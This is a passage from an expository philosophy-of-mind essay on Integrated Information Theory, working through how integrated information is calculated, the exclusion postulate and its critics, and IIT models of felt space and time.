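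Even so, the argument shows only that the basis of an experience must be integrated. Supporters of IIT claim much more, that an experience is identical to a structure of integrated causes and effects. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, call this a case of mistaken identity. They argue that Φ measures how effectively a network with specialised parts spreads information to all of them, and that this combination serves a different function in the human cortex from the one IIT assigns to it. They also argue that IIT would make electrical power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks conscious. In a commentary, Desmond and Huneman agree that this dilutes the concept of consciousness, and propose interpreting the same measures as measures of agency.

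The objection that IIT would make power grids conscious is weaker than it seems. Most people are confident that a power grid has no experience because it neither looks nor acts like an animal, and supporters of IIT deny that looks and actions settle the matter. Merker and colleagues make a better objection, that IIT is wrong to equate consciousness with integration. Even if the two always occurred together in brains, integration might be a precondition of consciousness, or a by-product of something else the brain does.

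Albantakis and colleagues argue that their postulates are sufficient for consciousness as well as necessary. They list other common features of experience, including space, the flow of time, mood and a sense of self. Since one can conceive of an experience without any given one of these, they conclude that no further physical property is required. But this assumes that every physical requirement shows up as a feature of experience. Someone could describe everything about how a flame looks and feels without discovering that it needs oxygen. Consciousness might similarly need living cells, or a particular kind of electrical activity, even if nothing in experience reveals this.

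### What a cut has to damage

The remaining premise defines physical unity as a system's resistance to cutting. Albantakis and colleagues base this on the principle that "nothing exists more than the least it exists." By this principle, a system is only as unified as it is across its weakest seam. Marshall and colleagues explain how to find that seam and measure the damage:

1. Make a table of transition probabilities. For each state the system could be in, it gives the probability of every next state. An experimenter would have to set the system to each state in turn, since merely watching would mix up causes with coincidences. Everything outside the system stays fixed as it is now.
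2. Find the system's cause state and effect state, the past and next states for which its intrinsic information is highest.
3. Divide the units into two or more parts. For each part, cut the signals it receives from the rest, the signals it sends to the rest, or both. To cut a signal is to replace it with random noise, so that a unit's response becomes an average over everything the signal could have been.
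4. Calculate the loss on the effect side and on the cause side:

   φ_e = p(effect | now) × log₂ [ p(effect | now) / p_cut(effect | now) ]

   φ_c = p(cause | now) × log₂ [ p(now | cause) / p_cut(now | cause) ]

Here p_cut is the probability after the cut. If a cut makes the state more likely, the loss counts as 0. The loss for this cut is the smaller of φ_e and φ_c, because in IIT a system must both have causes and produce effects to exist.
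5. Do this for every possible cut, and divide each loss by the largest loss that cut could cause in any system of the same size. The cut with the smallest result is the minimum partition. The system's φ_s is the undivided loss for that cut.

Marshall and colleagues proved that the largest possible loss equals the number of connections that the cut would sever if every unit were connected to every other. Dividing the loss by this maximum makes cuts of different sizes comparable. In a system of 100 units, isolating one unit in both directions severs at most 198 connections, while separating one half from the other severs up to 5,000. Without the division, the cut with the smallest loss would often be one that isolates a single unit, simply because it severs few connections. The division allows the method to identify a narrow bridge between two large groups.

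#### Two units that copy each other

Suppose A and B are both on, and each always copies the other's state from a moment before. Both will certainly be on a moment from now, and both must have been on a moment ago.

If noise replaces the signal from A to B, A still turns on, but B turns on only half the time. The probability that both are on falls from 1 to ½, so the loss on the effect side is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. The loss on the cause side is the same. This cut severs one possible connection, so the loss relative to the maximum is 1/1 = 1. If noise replaces both signals, the probability falls to ¼ and the loss is 2 ibits. That cut severs two connections, so the relative loss is again 2/2 = 1.

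The cuts are therefore tied for the minimum partition, and φ_s could be 1 or 2. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by taking the cut with the larger loss, which gives φ_s = 2. They justify this with their other principle, that what exists is what exists the most. But they also list the treatment of ties among the choices still open to further evaluation, and here that choice doubles φ_s.

Noise lowers φ_s. If each unit copies the other correctly nine times in ten, the probability that both stay on is 0.81. Cutting one signal reduces this to 0.45, and cutting both reduces it to 0.25. The losses are about 0.69 and 1.37, which are tied again after the division, so φ_s is 1.37. Under the 2026 revision of intrinsic information by Mayner and colleagues, the noisy pair would score higher, because a pair whose next state is certain would have no intrinsic information to lose.

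The number of cells in a system is a poor guide to how integrated it is. Albantakis and colleagues calculated φ_s for a ring of six units that each copy the one before, with slight noise, and got 1.74 ibits. With perfect copying it would be 2, the same as for the pair, even in a ring of a million units, because cutting two connections splits a ring of any size in two.

#### A one-way chain

Now suppose that A influences B, but B does not influence A. Replacing the signal from A to B with noise would still cause a loss. But another possible cut replaces the signals from B to A, and since there are none, its loss is 0. This makes it the minimum partition, so φ_s is 0. The same is true of a one-way chain of any length. In general, φ_s is 0 unless each unit can influence every other, directly or through other units.

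Tononi's 2004 paper counted a chain of four elements, in which each influences the next, as a single complex with a Φ of 10 bits. This first version of Φ added the information passing in the two directions, so the total could be positive even if one direction carried none. Under IIT 4.0, signals have to make a difference in both directions.

Albantakis and colleagues argue that a unit which cannot affect the rest of a system, or which the rest cannot affect, is not truly part of it. This is plausible for a subject. If some of the woman's neurons only received input from the others, removing them would change nothing for the others. But Tononi also appealed to the unity of experience in 2004, and his formula and theirs disagree about whether a chain is one thing. So the unity of experience does not determine what physical unity is. That takes a further assumption about what counts as a part,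 which a critic could reject while accepting that experience is unified.

Klein raises another difficulty about single units. In 2014, supporters of IIT counted a photodiode as minimally conscious, although something without components has nothing to integrate. Albantakis and colleagues still allow complexes of one unit, which they call monads. One could reply that a thing without parts is trivially undivided, but then integration cannot be about many parts coming together, which seemed to explain the unity of a scene with colours, shapes and a voice.

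### Four units with three kinds of wiring

The systems that Marshall and colleagues used to study integration show how much it depends on the pattern of connections. Each consists of four on-off units, A, B, C and D, all currently off. Every unit receives signals from all four, including itself, with weights that add up to 1. The units are moderately noisy, so one whose inputs are all off stays off with probability 0.953. The systems differ only in how they distribute the weights.

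In one system, four units form a loop with strong connections in one direction (0.4) and slightly weaker ones in the other (0.3). Each unit also connects weakly to itself (0.2) and to the unit opposite (0.1). Even the cut that does the least relative damage, which separates two neighbours from the other two in both directions, gives a φ_s of 0.3393 ibits, or 48.1 percent of the system's intrinsic information.

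In another example, A, B and C are fairly strongly connected to one another (0.3), while D is more weakly connected to them (0.2) and depends mostly on itself (0.4). Here φ_s is only 0.0628, or 10.0 percent of the intrinsic information. The minimum partition cuts only the signals from D to the others. If noise replaces those signals, A, B and C each still stay off with a probability of about 0.91. If noise instead replaces the signals from the others to D, D's probability of staying off drops to 0.73. D depends on the other three more than they depend on D, and φ_s reflects the weaker dependence.

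The last system consists of two pairs, A with B and C with D. Connections are strong within each pair (0.4) and weak between pairs (0.15), and each unit has a moderate connection to itself (0.3). The minimum partition separates the pairs, and φ_s is 0.1477, or 21.2 percent of the intrinsic information.

This last result can be checked by hand. After the cut, two of each unit's four inputs are random, and the probability that it stays off falls from 0.953 to 0.876. For the four units together, the logarithm in the formula is 4 × log₂(0.953 / 0.876), or about 0.49. Multiplying this by the probability that all four units stay off (0.953⁴ = 0.82) gives a loss of 0.40 on the effect side. On the cause side, the multiplier is only 0.30, because the present state could also have followed from other states, such as one with a single unit on, and the loss is 0.15. φ_s is the smaller of the two losses,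 0.15. A cut in just one direction between the pairs causes half the loss and severs half as many possible connections, so without the tie rule φ_s could equally be 0.07.

Dividing φ_s by the percentages gives the intrinsic information of the three systems, about 0.71, 0.63 and 0.70 ibits. These values are close, while the highest φ_s is more than five times the lowest. Intrinsic information therefore cannot substitute for a measure of integration, even among systems with the same number of equally noisy units. A single weakly connected unit can also limit the integration of the entire system, however well integrated the others are.

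### Why the cortex and not the cerebellum?

The cerebellum has several times as many neurons as the cortex, huge numbers of synapses, and orderly input from the senses. Yet people whose cerebellum is damaged or missing seem to lose very little of their experience. But damage to particular parts of the cortex can remove the ability to see colour or movement, and also to imagine it or dream in it. So neither the number of neurons nor the amount of processing explains which part of the brain supports consciousness.

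Tononi attributes the difference to wiring. Cortical areas and groups of neurons specialise in different things, and dense connections let them affect one another quickly, even over long distances. The cerebellum consists of patches that work largely independently. This seems well suited to running many quick, separate routines, such as those involved in walking, but it leaves only weak connections between the patches.

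Tononi tested the idea in simulations with the 2004 version of Φ. He started with random connections and adjusted them to make Φ as high as possible. In the best networks, which reached 74 bits, each element had its own pattern of connections and could reach all the others. Φ fell considerably when he made the connections uniform or rearranged them into small modules. He then simulated a network more like the cerebellum, with three modules of eight strongly connected elements and little interaction between modules. It split into three complexes of 20 bits each. Adding modules would increase the number of complexes but not their size.

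The examples in IIT 4.0 lead to the same expectation. Albantakis and colleagues compared networks of six units in the same state. A network of three weakly linked pairs split into three complexes, while one whose specialised units had partly overlapping inputs and outputs formed a single complex. They think the cortex, especially towards the back, is a dense three-dimensional lattice of specialised neurons that resembles the second network.

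The same reasoning applies to other parts of the nervous system. Signals also loop from the cortex through deeper structures, including the basal ganglia, and back. These loops are important for thought and action but do not seem to contribute directly to experience. Like the ring of copying units, they are easy to break, so Albantakis and colleagues expect the loops to have a much lower φ_s than a large lattice. The retina sends signals to the cortex but receives hardly any back, so a one-way cut between them would do little damage. This fits Tononi's observation that adults blinded by retinal damage still have vivid visual dreams.

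A good theory should also explain why consciousness fades in dreamless sleep even though the anatomy of the cortex stays the same. According to Albantakis and colleagues, changes in brain chemistry during early deep sleep make neurons switch between active and silent periods, which stops connections between groups of neurons from having their usual effects. A network that is well integrated during waking then develops divisions. Integration would therefore explain differences both between parts of the brain and between states of the same part, and an inference to a good explanation requires that kind of breadth.

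Explaining the contrast between cortex and cerebellum gives IIT some support, but less than a successful prediction would. The contrast was well known before the theory existed, and Tononi's 2004 paper opens with it as something to explain. The support is weaker still because supporters of other theories can also point to differences in wiring. IIT's explanation also relies on simulations of a few dozen units at most, and nobody has calculated φ_s for a cortex or a cerebellum.

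Barrett and colleagues argue that more computing power would not be enough to solve this problem. The table of transition probabilities assumes that a system's next state depends only on its present state, which is false for brains as scientists usually describe them. For example, a neuron that has just fired is briefly less able to fire again, so knowing that it is silent now is not enough to predict what it will do next. One could include the time since the last pulse in the present state, but IIT requires comparing all possible ways of dividing a system into units, states and time steps. If even one of these leaves out relevant history, they argue, the calculation has no definite result. They take no position on whether a revision can solve the problem. For now, the claim that the cortex has a higher φ_s than the cerebellum rests on an analogy with small networks and could fail for real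 neurons.

Patients who lose the cerebellum can report that their own experience survives, which suggests that the cerebellum was not part of the subject who is reporting, but they cannot report whether the cerebellum had any experience of its own. By IIT's logic, each cerebellar module would be a complex with a φ_s above 0, and so a very simple subject alongside the one who reports.

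## Exclusion: which cells make up the subject

Integration alone does not determine how many subjects a brain contains. If a large group of neurons in the woman's cortex is integrated and supports her view of her brother, it would still be integrated with one neuron more or one fewer. Eight units form 255 different sets, and 300 neurons form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. If every integrated set were a subject, the woman's brain would contain a vast number of other subjects, many with almost the same experience as hers.

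Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, connects this to a puzzle about clouds that the philosopher Peter Unger raised in 1980. A cloud has no sharp edge, so countless slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. We could avoid the puzzle by saying that, strictly speaking, clouds don't exist, but we can't say the same of subjects, since the woman can hardly doubt that she exists.

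### One winner among overlapping sets

IIT addresses the problem with its exclusion axiom and postulate. The axiom states that every experience is definite, containing neither less nor more than it does. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, someone who wakes and sees a bedroom does not have an experience of only its left side, or one that includes the wall behind their head. Tononi and Koch write in *Consciousness* that experience also flows at a definite speed, and that each experience lasts about a tenth of a second.

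According to the exclusion postulate, the physical basis of an experience is one definite set of units, called a complex, whose φ_s is higher than that of every set overlapping it. Two sets overlap if they share even one unit, so no neuron can belong to two complexes at once. The justification is again that "what exists is what exists the most". If φ_s measures how far a set exists as one thing, units shared by several sets should be assigned to the set with the highest φ_s.

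The postulate does not obviously follow from the axiom, and Moon (2019) finds the relationship between the two unclear. The axiom is about what one experience contains, so it doesn't rule out a second, equally definite experience belonging to a slightly smaller set of the same neurons. The woman could not detect that other experience by attending to her own. Barrett and colleagues think exclusion is the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious, though they consider it a reasonable assumption.

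Tononi and Koch also appeal to economy. They argue that if a neuron acted as part of many overlapping systems, the difference it makes would be counted many times, and the extra systems would explain nothing further. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, replies that it is often unclear which entities are unnecessary, especially when one is part of another. For example, it is unclear whether accepting a proton and an electron makes the hydrogen atom superfluous. A wall and its bricks both hold up a roof, but nobody concludes that the roof has two supports or that the bricks do nothing. Economy therefore gives some reason to prefer fewer subjects, but it does not show that only the most integrated set can be a subject.

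### The search for complexes

To find the complexes in a network, one proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate φ_s for every possible set of units.
2. Take the set with the highest φ_s as the first complex.
3. Remove its units from the search. They still count as part of the fixed background for the others.
4. Repeat with the units that remain, until none are left or no remaining set has a φ_s above 0.

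Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, a, B and C, where the lowercase letter means the unit is off. The pair aB has a φ_s of 0.17 ibits, compared with 0.04 for a alone and 0.13 for all three. The pair is therefore a complex. C is outside it, even though C is connected to both units, because adding C would make the whole less integrated.

Marshall and colleagues analyze a larger system of eight units. Units A to E form a loop, in which each receives a strong signal (weight 0.45) from the unit before it and weaker ones from the other three. F depends mostly on itself (0.769). G and H depend mostly on each other (also 0.769) but are much noisier than the rest. All connections between these three groups are very weak (0.033). They find three complexes: {F} with a φ_s of 0.49, {A, B, C, D, E} with 0.12, and {G, H} with 0.06.

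Building up the second complex from A shows why it has five units. Intrinsic information rises with every unit added, but φ_s stays low for the first four sets because a cut can block the signals into A without severing any strong connection. Adding E closes the loop, so every unit has a strong input from within the set, and φ_s jumps. Adding F, G or H then creates a new place where a cut severs only weak connections, and φ_s falls again. The border therefore comes from comparing whole sets, and nobody has to decide how weak a connection must be to mark the edge of a subject. This is an advantage over the simple cut-off in link strength, which made the boundary question so hard to answer.

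The highest score, however, belongs to a single unit, F. Its value is easy to check by hand if all eight units are off. F then stays off with probability 0.88. If F were on and the others off, it would turn off with probability 0.25. The average of these two probabilities is 0.57. The chance that F was already off a moment ago is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.25), or 0.78. The cause side therefore gives 0.78 × log₂(0.88 / 0.57), or about 0.49, and the effect side gives 0.56. F's score is the lower of the two.

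The single unit F has no parts to separate, so its integrated information equals its intrinsic information. Every larger set is credited only with the information it would lose if cut where its parts are most weakly connected, which gives single units an advantage when sets are compared. Cea and Signorelli (2025), in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, share Klein's doubt that something without parts can be integrated, and add that by IIT's own postulates intrinsic information is not enough for consciousness.

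F's score does not stop A to E from forming a subject, because the two sets have no unit in common. F's experience is also not necessarily the richest, since richness depends on Φ. But any larger set that included F would need a φ_s above 0.49 to be a subject. In a brain, a neuron that mostly depended on itself could therefore remain outside the complex that surrounds it. By the 2023 formula, a lone unit with two states never scores above 1 ibit, so small, tightly connected clusters may be more serious competitors to a large complex. For the consensus view to be true under IIT, some large set of neurons must have a higher φ_s than every neuron and every cluster within it. The formulas don't guarantee this, because adding cells can create weak connections between parts of the set.

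### Neurons or molecules?

The same rule is meant to determine the grain, meaning what the units are and over what timescale they act. For human consciousness, Tononi and Koch expect the units to be neurons acting over about 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules acting over nanoseconds.

Noise can favour a coarser description of a system over a finer one, even though the finer one leaves nothing out. For example, three on-off molecules are all on, and at each step every molecule adopts the state that most of the three were in, with a 10 percent chance of error. All three stay on with probability 0.73, and four past states are equally likely to have led to the present one. Described as three units, the system has intrinsic information of 0.73 on the effect side and only 0.25 on the cause side. Described as a single unit that is on whenever most of its molecules are, it stays on with probability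 0.97 and has intrinsic information of 0.93 on both sides.

Supporters of IIT restrict which groupings count, since otherwise one could create causal power just by redescribing things. A group counts as a unit only if its φ_s is higher than that of any system made from some of its parts. The three molecules fail this test when they are all on. If noise replaces the signals from one of them, the other two still form a majority, so the cut changes nothing and the trio's φ_s is 0. Here the redundancy that makes the group reliable also makes it divisible. A neuron has many interchangeable molecules too, so it isn't obvious that neurons would pass.

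Barrett and colleagues add that nobody has investigated how to search all possible grains for the highest value. They are also unsure whether the values stay finite as one divides the units' states ever more finely. If they don't, there is no highest value, and the rule doesn't pick out any grain.

The rule allows one kind of nesting. According to Tononi and Koch, a mitochondrion, which helps supply a cell with energy, could be a complex inside a neuron that is part of a larger complex, provided the two complexes' causes and effects do not overlap at the relevant scales.

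### Joining two brains

About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch imagine weakening them gradually. At some point, they predict, a minimal further change would split one experience into two. They also imagine engineers connecting the brains of two people who are talking. When the pair became more integrated than either brain, both people's minds would disappear and a single "Über-mind" would replace them. They used the 2014 version of the theory, which compared systems by Φ, but the same reasoning applies to φ_s.

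The change from two subjects to one is sudden. Suppose, for illustration, that each brain has a φ_s of 10 and each new fibre raises the φ_s of the combined system by 0.1. With 99 fibres, the combined system has a φ_s of 9.9, so there are two subjects. With 101, it has a φ_s of 10.1, so there is one. The physical change is gradual, but the combined system either has a higher φ_s than each brain or it does not. Neither person need behave differently as the last fibres are added, so an observer might have no sign that two subjects had become one.

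### Crowds and nations

Two people talking affect each other even though no nerve fibres connect their brains, so the pair is integrated to some degree. But it has far less integrated information than either brain alone, so exclusion implies that there are two subjects and no third one made of both. Tononi and Koch conclude that there is likewise nothing it is like to be the United States.

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should expect the opposite. Materialists think rabbits are conscious, and they would presumably accept that aliens who talked and behaved like us were too, whatever their bodies were like. He imagines squid-like aliens who think with detachable limbs that exchange light signals, and mammoth-like ones whose heads contain ten million cooperating insects instead of neurons. If these aliens are conscious, then a conscious being can have parts that are separated in space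 or are themselves animals. The United States takes in information, regulates itself and responds to its surroundings, perhaps with at least a rabbit's intelligence. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Supporters of IIT can reject the step from behaviour to consciousness, because in their theory consciousness depends on the internal pattern of causes. The mammoth-like alien might be one subject or ten million, and we could not tell which from its conversation. Schwitzgebel replies that Tononi already grants a little experience to a photodiode, so the strangeness of a group mind is a poor reason for ruling one out. This is a fair reply to an appeal to intuition, but IIT rules out the nation because its citizens' brains have a higher φ_s, whether or not group minds seem strange.

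Schwitzgebel raises a harder objection. He imagines an election with so many voters and ballot measures that the nation becomes more integrated than any voter's brain. By the exclusion postulate, every voter would then lose consciousness, although all of them would go on talking as before. This would happen at an exact threshold, so one extra mail-in ballot could end the experience of millions. Real elections are probably nowhere near this threshold, but a theory that identifies experience with a physical structure must also be right about possible cases.

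### The body outside the complex

The woman's body includes her complex, together with her liver, bones and skin. These have much weaker links with her cortex than its neurons have with one another, so it is plausible that the body as a whole has a lower φ_s and is not a subject. But supporters of IIT 4.0 go further. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism* (Cea, Negro and Signorelli, 2023) explains that these supporters distinguish intrinsic entities, which are conscious and exist for themselves, from extrinsic ones, which exist only for an observer. They place bodies, rocks and planets in the second group and write that such things "do not truly exist".

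Cea and Signorelli think it is a mistake to conclude that whatever lacks awareness doesn't exist, even though being aware of oneself may be enough to prove that one exists. The view also has the odd result that changes to things that don't truly exist can end a subject that does. They propose, without changing any formula, that anything with causal power exists and that the highest φ_s only marks which systems are conscious.

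The proposal, however, conflicts with how supporters of IIT defend exclusion. They claim that only one of several overlapping sets can exist. If the woman's brain, her body and a thousand slightly smaller groups of her neurons all exist, supporters need a new argument that only one of them is conscious.

### Does a subject depend on its surroundings?

Mørch's objection relies on the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. A person's height is intrinsic, because changing only their surroundings cannot alter it. Being the tallest person in a room is extrinsic, because it can end when someone taller walks in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic, like height. Poison gas can end it, but only by affecting the brain. Having the highest φ_s among overlapping sets is like being the tallest. If having the highest φ_s is extrinsic and consciousness is intrinsic, the two cannot be identical.

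The clash is clearest when the fibres between the brain's two halves are repaired. The repair could stop each half from being a subject, even if nothing within either half had yet changed. Mørch also imagines a grid of linked brains that grows until, with perhaps the trillionth brain, its integration exceeds that of each brain in it. Brains far away would then instantly lose their separate consciousness, before any signal had reached them. Tononi told Mørch that noise would stop the grid's integration from growing indefinitely. Mørch answers that a noiseless grid still seems possible in principle.

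Blackmon's *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (2021) makes the objection more precise. Suppose someone builds an exact physical duplicate of part of a conscious brain and uses a simple playback device to feed it the same signals at the same moments. Under IIT, the original part is not a subject, because it lies within a larger complex, but the duplicate is one if it has no neighbour that is more highly integrated. Blackmon concludes that IIT allows "zombies", physical duplicates of conscious beings that lack consciousness. The word is a little misleading, since the neurons in the original part still contribute to the whole brain's experience, but two physically identical things still differ in whether they are subjects.

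Barrett and colleagues think this does not contradict IIT's own axiom of intrinsicality. They read the axiom as meaning that consciousness does not depend on any observer's point of view, which is compatible with its depending on neighbouring matter. Mørch reads it in a similar way. This reading avoids the contradiction, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the intuition that the woman's consciousness depends only on her.

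Other theories have the same difficulty. Mørch shows this with the global workspace theory, in which consciousness arises when a network makes information available to many parts of the brain. If we leave one neuron out of a workspace, the remaining neurons still form a slightly smaller workspace. Either both workspaces are conscious, or only the largest is, and whether a workspace is the largest depends on what lies outside it. Mørch argues that, in general, we have to give up one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems do not overlap, or that more basic properties constitute consciousness.

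Blackmon gives up the second claim and accepts that a brain hosts many overlapping subjects. This would treat the original and the duplicate alike, but IIT would lose part of its explanation of dreamless sleep, because a sleeping brain still has some integration and without exclusion would still be conscious to some degree. Dropping exclusion also would not make consciousness fully intrinsic in IIT. Integrated information also depends on the state of the units outside the system, which the formulas hold fixed, and Tononi agrees that a change in those units can alter the amount of integrated information without altering the system.

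Mørch suggests giving up the third claim and holding that the highest φ_s causes consciousness by a basic law of nature. Consciousness could then be intrinsic even though its cause is not. But this would add a law to physics that no physical measurement could detect. Every option therefore leaves the exclusion rule with a drawback, though such drawbacks are not unique to IIT.

### Ties

A rule that picks the highest value must also specify what happens in a tie. In the example of the joined brains, the combined system and each brain all score exactly 10 when there are 100 fibres. Marshall and colleagues hold that tied overlapping systems exclude one another and that the search continues without them. Albantakis and colleagues choose the next best system that is unique.

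Excluding tied systems can lead to strange results. Suppose three identical units are all in the same state, with the same connections to one another. By symmetry, the three possible pairs have equal φ_s. If the pairs score higher than the trio, they still drop out because they tie. The single units also tie, so the next unique system is the trio, even though the pairs are more integrated. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that what exists is what exists the most.

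Mørch notes that any rule for breaking ties may seem arbitrary, and that one could instead tolerate a few overlapping subjects, since exact ties would be rare. Noise in the brain would almost always prevent them. But Moon raises the related problem that the exclusion postulate can leave undetermined which experience a system has. If an experience is identical to a physical structure, the theory should not leave two candidates for it, even in rare cases.

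### One subject in place of many

Tononi and Koch claim that exclusion also solves the combination problem. In William James's example of twelve men who each think of one word, each man's brain is a complex, but the group is not, because it is less integrated than each brain. There is therefore no thirteenth mind to explain. When neurons do form one complex, any neuron that would have been a tiny subject alone stops being one, so there are no small experiences left to combine.

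This avoids James's objection to adding feelings up, but it doesn't explain why a larger subject should appear when the small ones vanish. To explain that, one has to accept IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, thinks that combining IIT with the view that experience is the inner nature of all matter would help with the combination problem. But Mørch finds the two theories incompatible as they stand because of the way IIT's grain is chosen. If neurons are the units of the woman's experience, it is unclear what inner nature the molecules inside them are supposed to have.

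IIT also has its own kind of panpsychism. Barrett and colleagues describe space and time as tiled with subjects, so that every piece of matter contributes to exactly one at any moment. The borders shift as matter moves and interacts. Most of the tiles are minimal subjects with almost no content, which supporters of IIT call "ontological dust". A tile has a rich experience only where matter is arranged in a very complex way, as in a cortex. This is compatible with Tononi and Koch's statement that a grain of sand feels nothing, since the grain can be a heap of tiny subjects without being one itself.

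Barrett and colleagues do not regard this as a reason to reject IIT. They argue that every position on consciousness looks implausible under scrutiny, including standard materialism, which does not explain how unconscious matter gives rise to experience. For readers who dislike the word "panpsychism", they suggest the term "proto-consciousness" for the dust. The new name would not reduce the number of subjects. If the theory is right, a human body contains an enormous number of minimal subjects and one rich subject, which is the only one able to report that it exists.

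## Structure and quantity: what Φ counts, and the objection from simple grids

The exclusion postulate determines which of the woman's neurons form a complex, but neither it nor a single number such as φ_s can explain why she sees her brother's face instead of smelling coffee. For that, supporters of IIT turn to their remaining axiom, composition, according to which every experience has a structure made of distinct things and the relations between them. For example, someone who wakes up in a bedroom experiences a wall, a bed and a body, and also experiences the body as lying on the bed.

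Supporters identify the experience with a matching physical structure, the Φ-structure. It consists of the causes and effects of groups of units within the complex, and the overlaps between them. Supporters claim that Φ, the summed integrated information of all these components, is the quantity of consciousness.

### Distinctions and relations

Albantakis and colleagues build the structure from a complex as follows:

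1. Take every group of units in the complex, from single units up to the whole. Six units form 63 groups.
2. For each group, find the units whose past state it specifies most irreducibly, and the units whose next state it specifies most irreducibly. These are the group's cause and effect. They need not be the same units as the group itself.
3. Calculate φ_d, the group's integrated information, in much the same way as φ_s, but by cutting the group's links to its cause and effect.
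4. Keep the group if φ_d is above 0 and its cause and effect agree with the states that the complex as a whole specifies. The group with its cause and effect is then a distinction.
5. Look for overlaps. If the causes or effects of several distinctions include the same unit in the same state, a relation binds them. To find its integrated information, φ_r, spread each distinction's φ_d evenly over the units in its cause and effect, add up the share that falls on the overlapping units, and take the smallest of these shares.
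6. Add up every φ_d and φ_r. The total is Φ.

Suppose a system has three units, a, b and c. If its only distinction specifies all three together, nothing in the structure singles out a. If there are also distinctions for a, b and c separately, the structure contains three items and a group, but no order. Adding distinctions for the pairs ab and bc, but not ac, puts b in the middle.

### A ring and a lattice

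Albantakis and colleagues' ring of six copying units has a φ_s of 1.74 ibits, but its Φ is only 7.65. Each unit copies the one before it with probability 0.982, so it specifies one distinction, whose cause is the unit before it and whose effect is the unit after it. The distinction's φ_d is 0.982 × log₂(0.982 / 0.5), or 0.956. Larger groups of units add no distinctions, because they can be cut into separate copiers without loss. The six distinctions contribute 5.74 to Φ.

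Two distinctions overlap if the effect of one is the cause of the other, which is true of the six pairs of units two places apart. But in the example, unit A is on and the others are off, so in the two pairs that include A, the units specify opposite states for the unit between them, and those pairs don't count. Each of the other four pairs has a relation with a value of half of 0.956, which adds 1.91 and brings the total to 7.65.

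The second system is a lattice of six specialised units, each with its own mix of inputs and outputs that partly overlaps with the others'. In the same state as the ring, 27 of its 63 groups specify distinctions, there are more than 1.5 million relations among them, and Φ is 11,452 ibits. That is about 1,500 times the value for the ring, which also has six units. The average relation contributes less than a hundredth of an ibit, so the large total comes from the number of relations rather than their strength.

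The number of relations can grow very quickly. If 20 distinctions all specify the same unit in the same state, every selection of two or more of them forms a relation, which makes 1,048,555 relations. A twenty-first distinction would roughly double the number. Albantakis and colleagues give the upper limit for n units as 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1. For nine units, that limit exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

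If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a few more neurons in the right places could multiply a person's consciousness by an enormous factor. The composition axiom gives little reason to believe this, because it is the claim that experience has a structure, not that the amount of experience is a sum over the structure's parts. One could accept the structure but count only the distinctions, or take the logarithm of the sum. The ring would still score lower than the lattice, but by a factor of about four or five instead of 1,500.

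Silent units also contribute. In a network of five units, Albantakis and colleagues found 23 distinctions, 13,740 relations and a Φ of 22.26. When they switched one unit off, the network still had 23 distinctions, but fewer relations and a somewhat lower Φ. When they instead fixed the unit so that it could never turn on, the complex shrank to four units and Φ fell to 3.35. A silent neuron is therefore part of the experience as long as it is able to fire. By the same reasoning, a network could have a rich experience even if all its units were silent.

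### Why space would feel extended

*Of maps and grids* (2021) points out that a full account of how the brain turns the eyes towards a dot would not explain why the dot appears at a place in an extended scene. Haun and Tononi try to explain this in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019) with the Φ-structure of a grid, because parts of the visual cortex are laid out like one.

Haun and Tononi begin with the experience of looking at the night sky. One can pick out spots of any size anywhere in it, and the spots have characteristic relations. Two spots can overlap in a smaller spot (connection), two overlapping spots together make a larger one (fusion), and spots contain other spots (inclusion). They argue that these relations make the sky feel extended, and that location, size and distance follow from them.

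The model is a line of eight on-off units, A to H, all off. Each unit has a strong connection to itself and weaker ones to its immediate neighbours. Of the 255 possible groups, 133 specify distinctions, which is exactly the number of groups with no gap longer than one unit. Units A and C both act on B, so separating them causes a loss, but A and D share no neighbour.

The distinctions have the same relations that Haun and Tononi found in the experience of the sky. For example, CDE and DEF are distinctions, and so are their overlap, DE, and their union, CDEF. Of the 133 distinctions, 118 satisfy connection. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the wiring, the network had more distinctions, 153, but none satisfied all three relations. They predict that changing the strength of connections in the cortex should warp a person's experience of space even if the activity stays the same.

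Given the wiring, the formulas determine which groups count and how they overlap. The scrambled network also shows that having many distinctions is not enough. But the link between distinctions and felt spots is only a proposal. Stretches of any line, including a ruler, overlap, combine and contain one another. The model therefore shows that a grid's causal structure has the right form to match felt space, but not that having this form feels like anything.

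### Why time would seem to flow

When a listener hears the fourth note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, the three before it still seem present, but slipping away. In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) divide this experienced present into overlapping moments, which behave like spots except that each points away from now and towards then.

Their model is a line of seven units, each connected to its neighbour on one side with strength 0.6 and on the other with strength 0.1. Outside the complex, a chain of input units passes a sound along step by step, so the line holds a record of roughly the last fifth of a second. The felt flow corresponds to the structure of the line in its current state and does not come from the sound's movement along the chain. Comolatti and colleagues conclude that experienced time "is a structure, not a process".

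Of 127 possible groups, 79 specify distinctions, which again fits the rule about gaps. The lopsided wiring shifts causes and effects in opposite directions, so the group CDEF, for example, has DEF as its cause and CDE as its effect. Its overlaps with other groups are also lopsided, which puts the groups in an order.

The asymmetry follows from the wiring, but its interpretation as time does not. Comolatti and colleagues identify the side towards which causes lean with now and the side towards which effects lean with then. They could have swapped the two without changing any number, and the calculation does not explain why an ordered structure should feel like passing time instead of, for example, a slope. Their account also focuses on the groups of adjacent units, which specify only about a third of the distinctions. If an experience is identical to the whole structure, the remaining distinctions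 should correspond to something too. The researchers also assume that the line belongs to a larger complex, and they do not know which part of the brain would contain it, though they suggest the auditory cortex.

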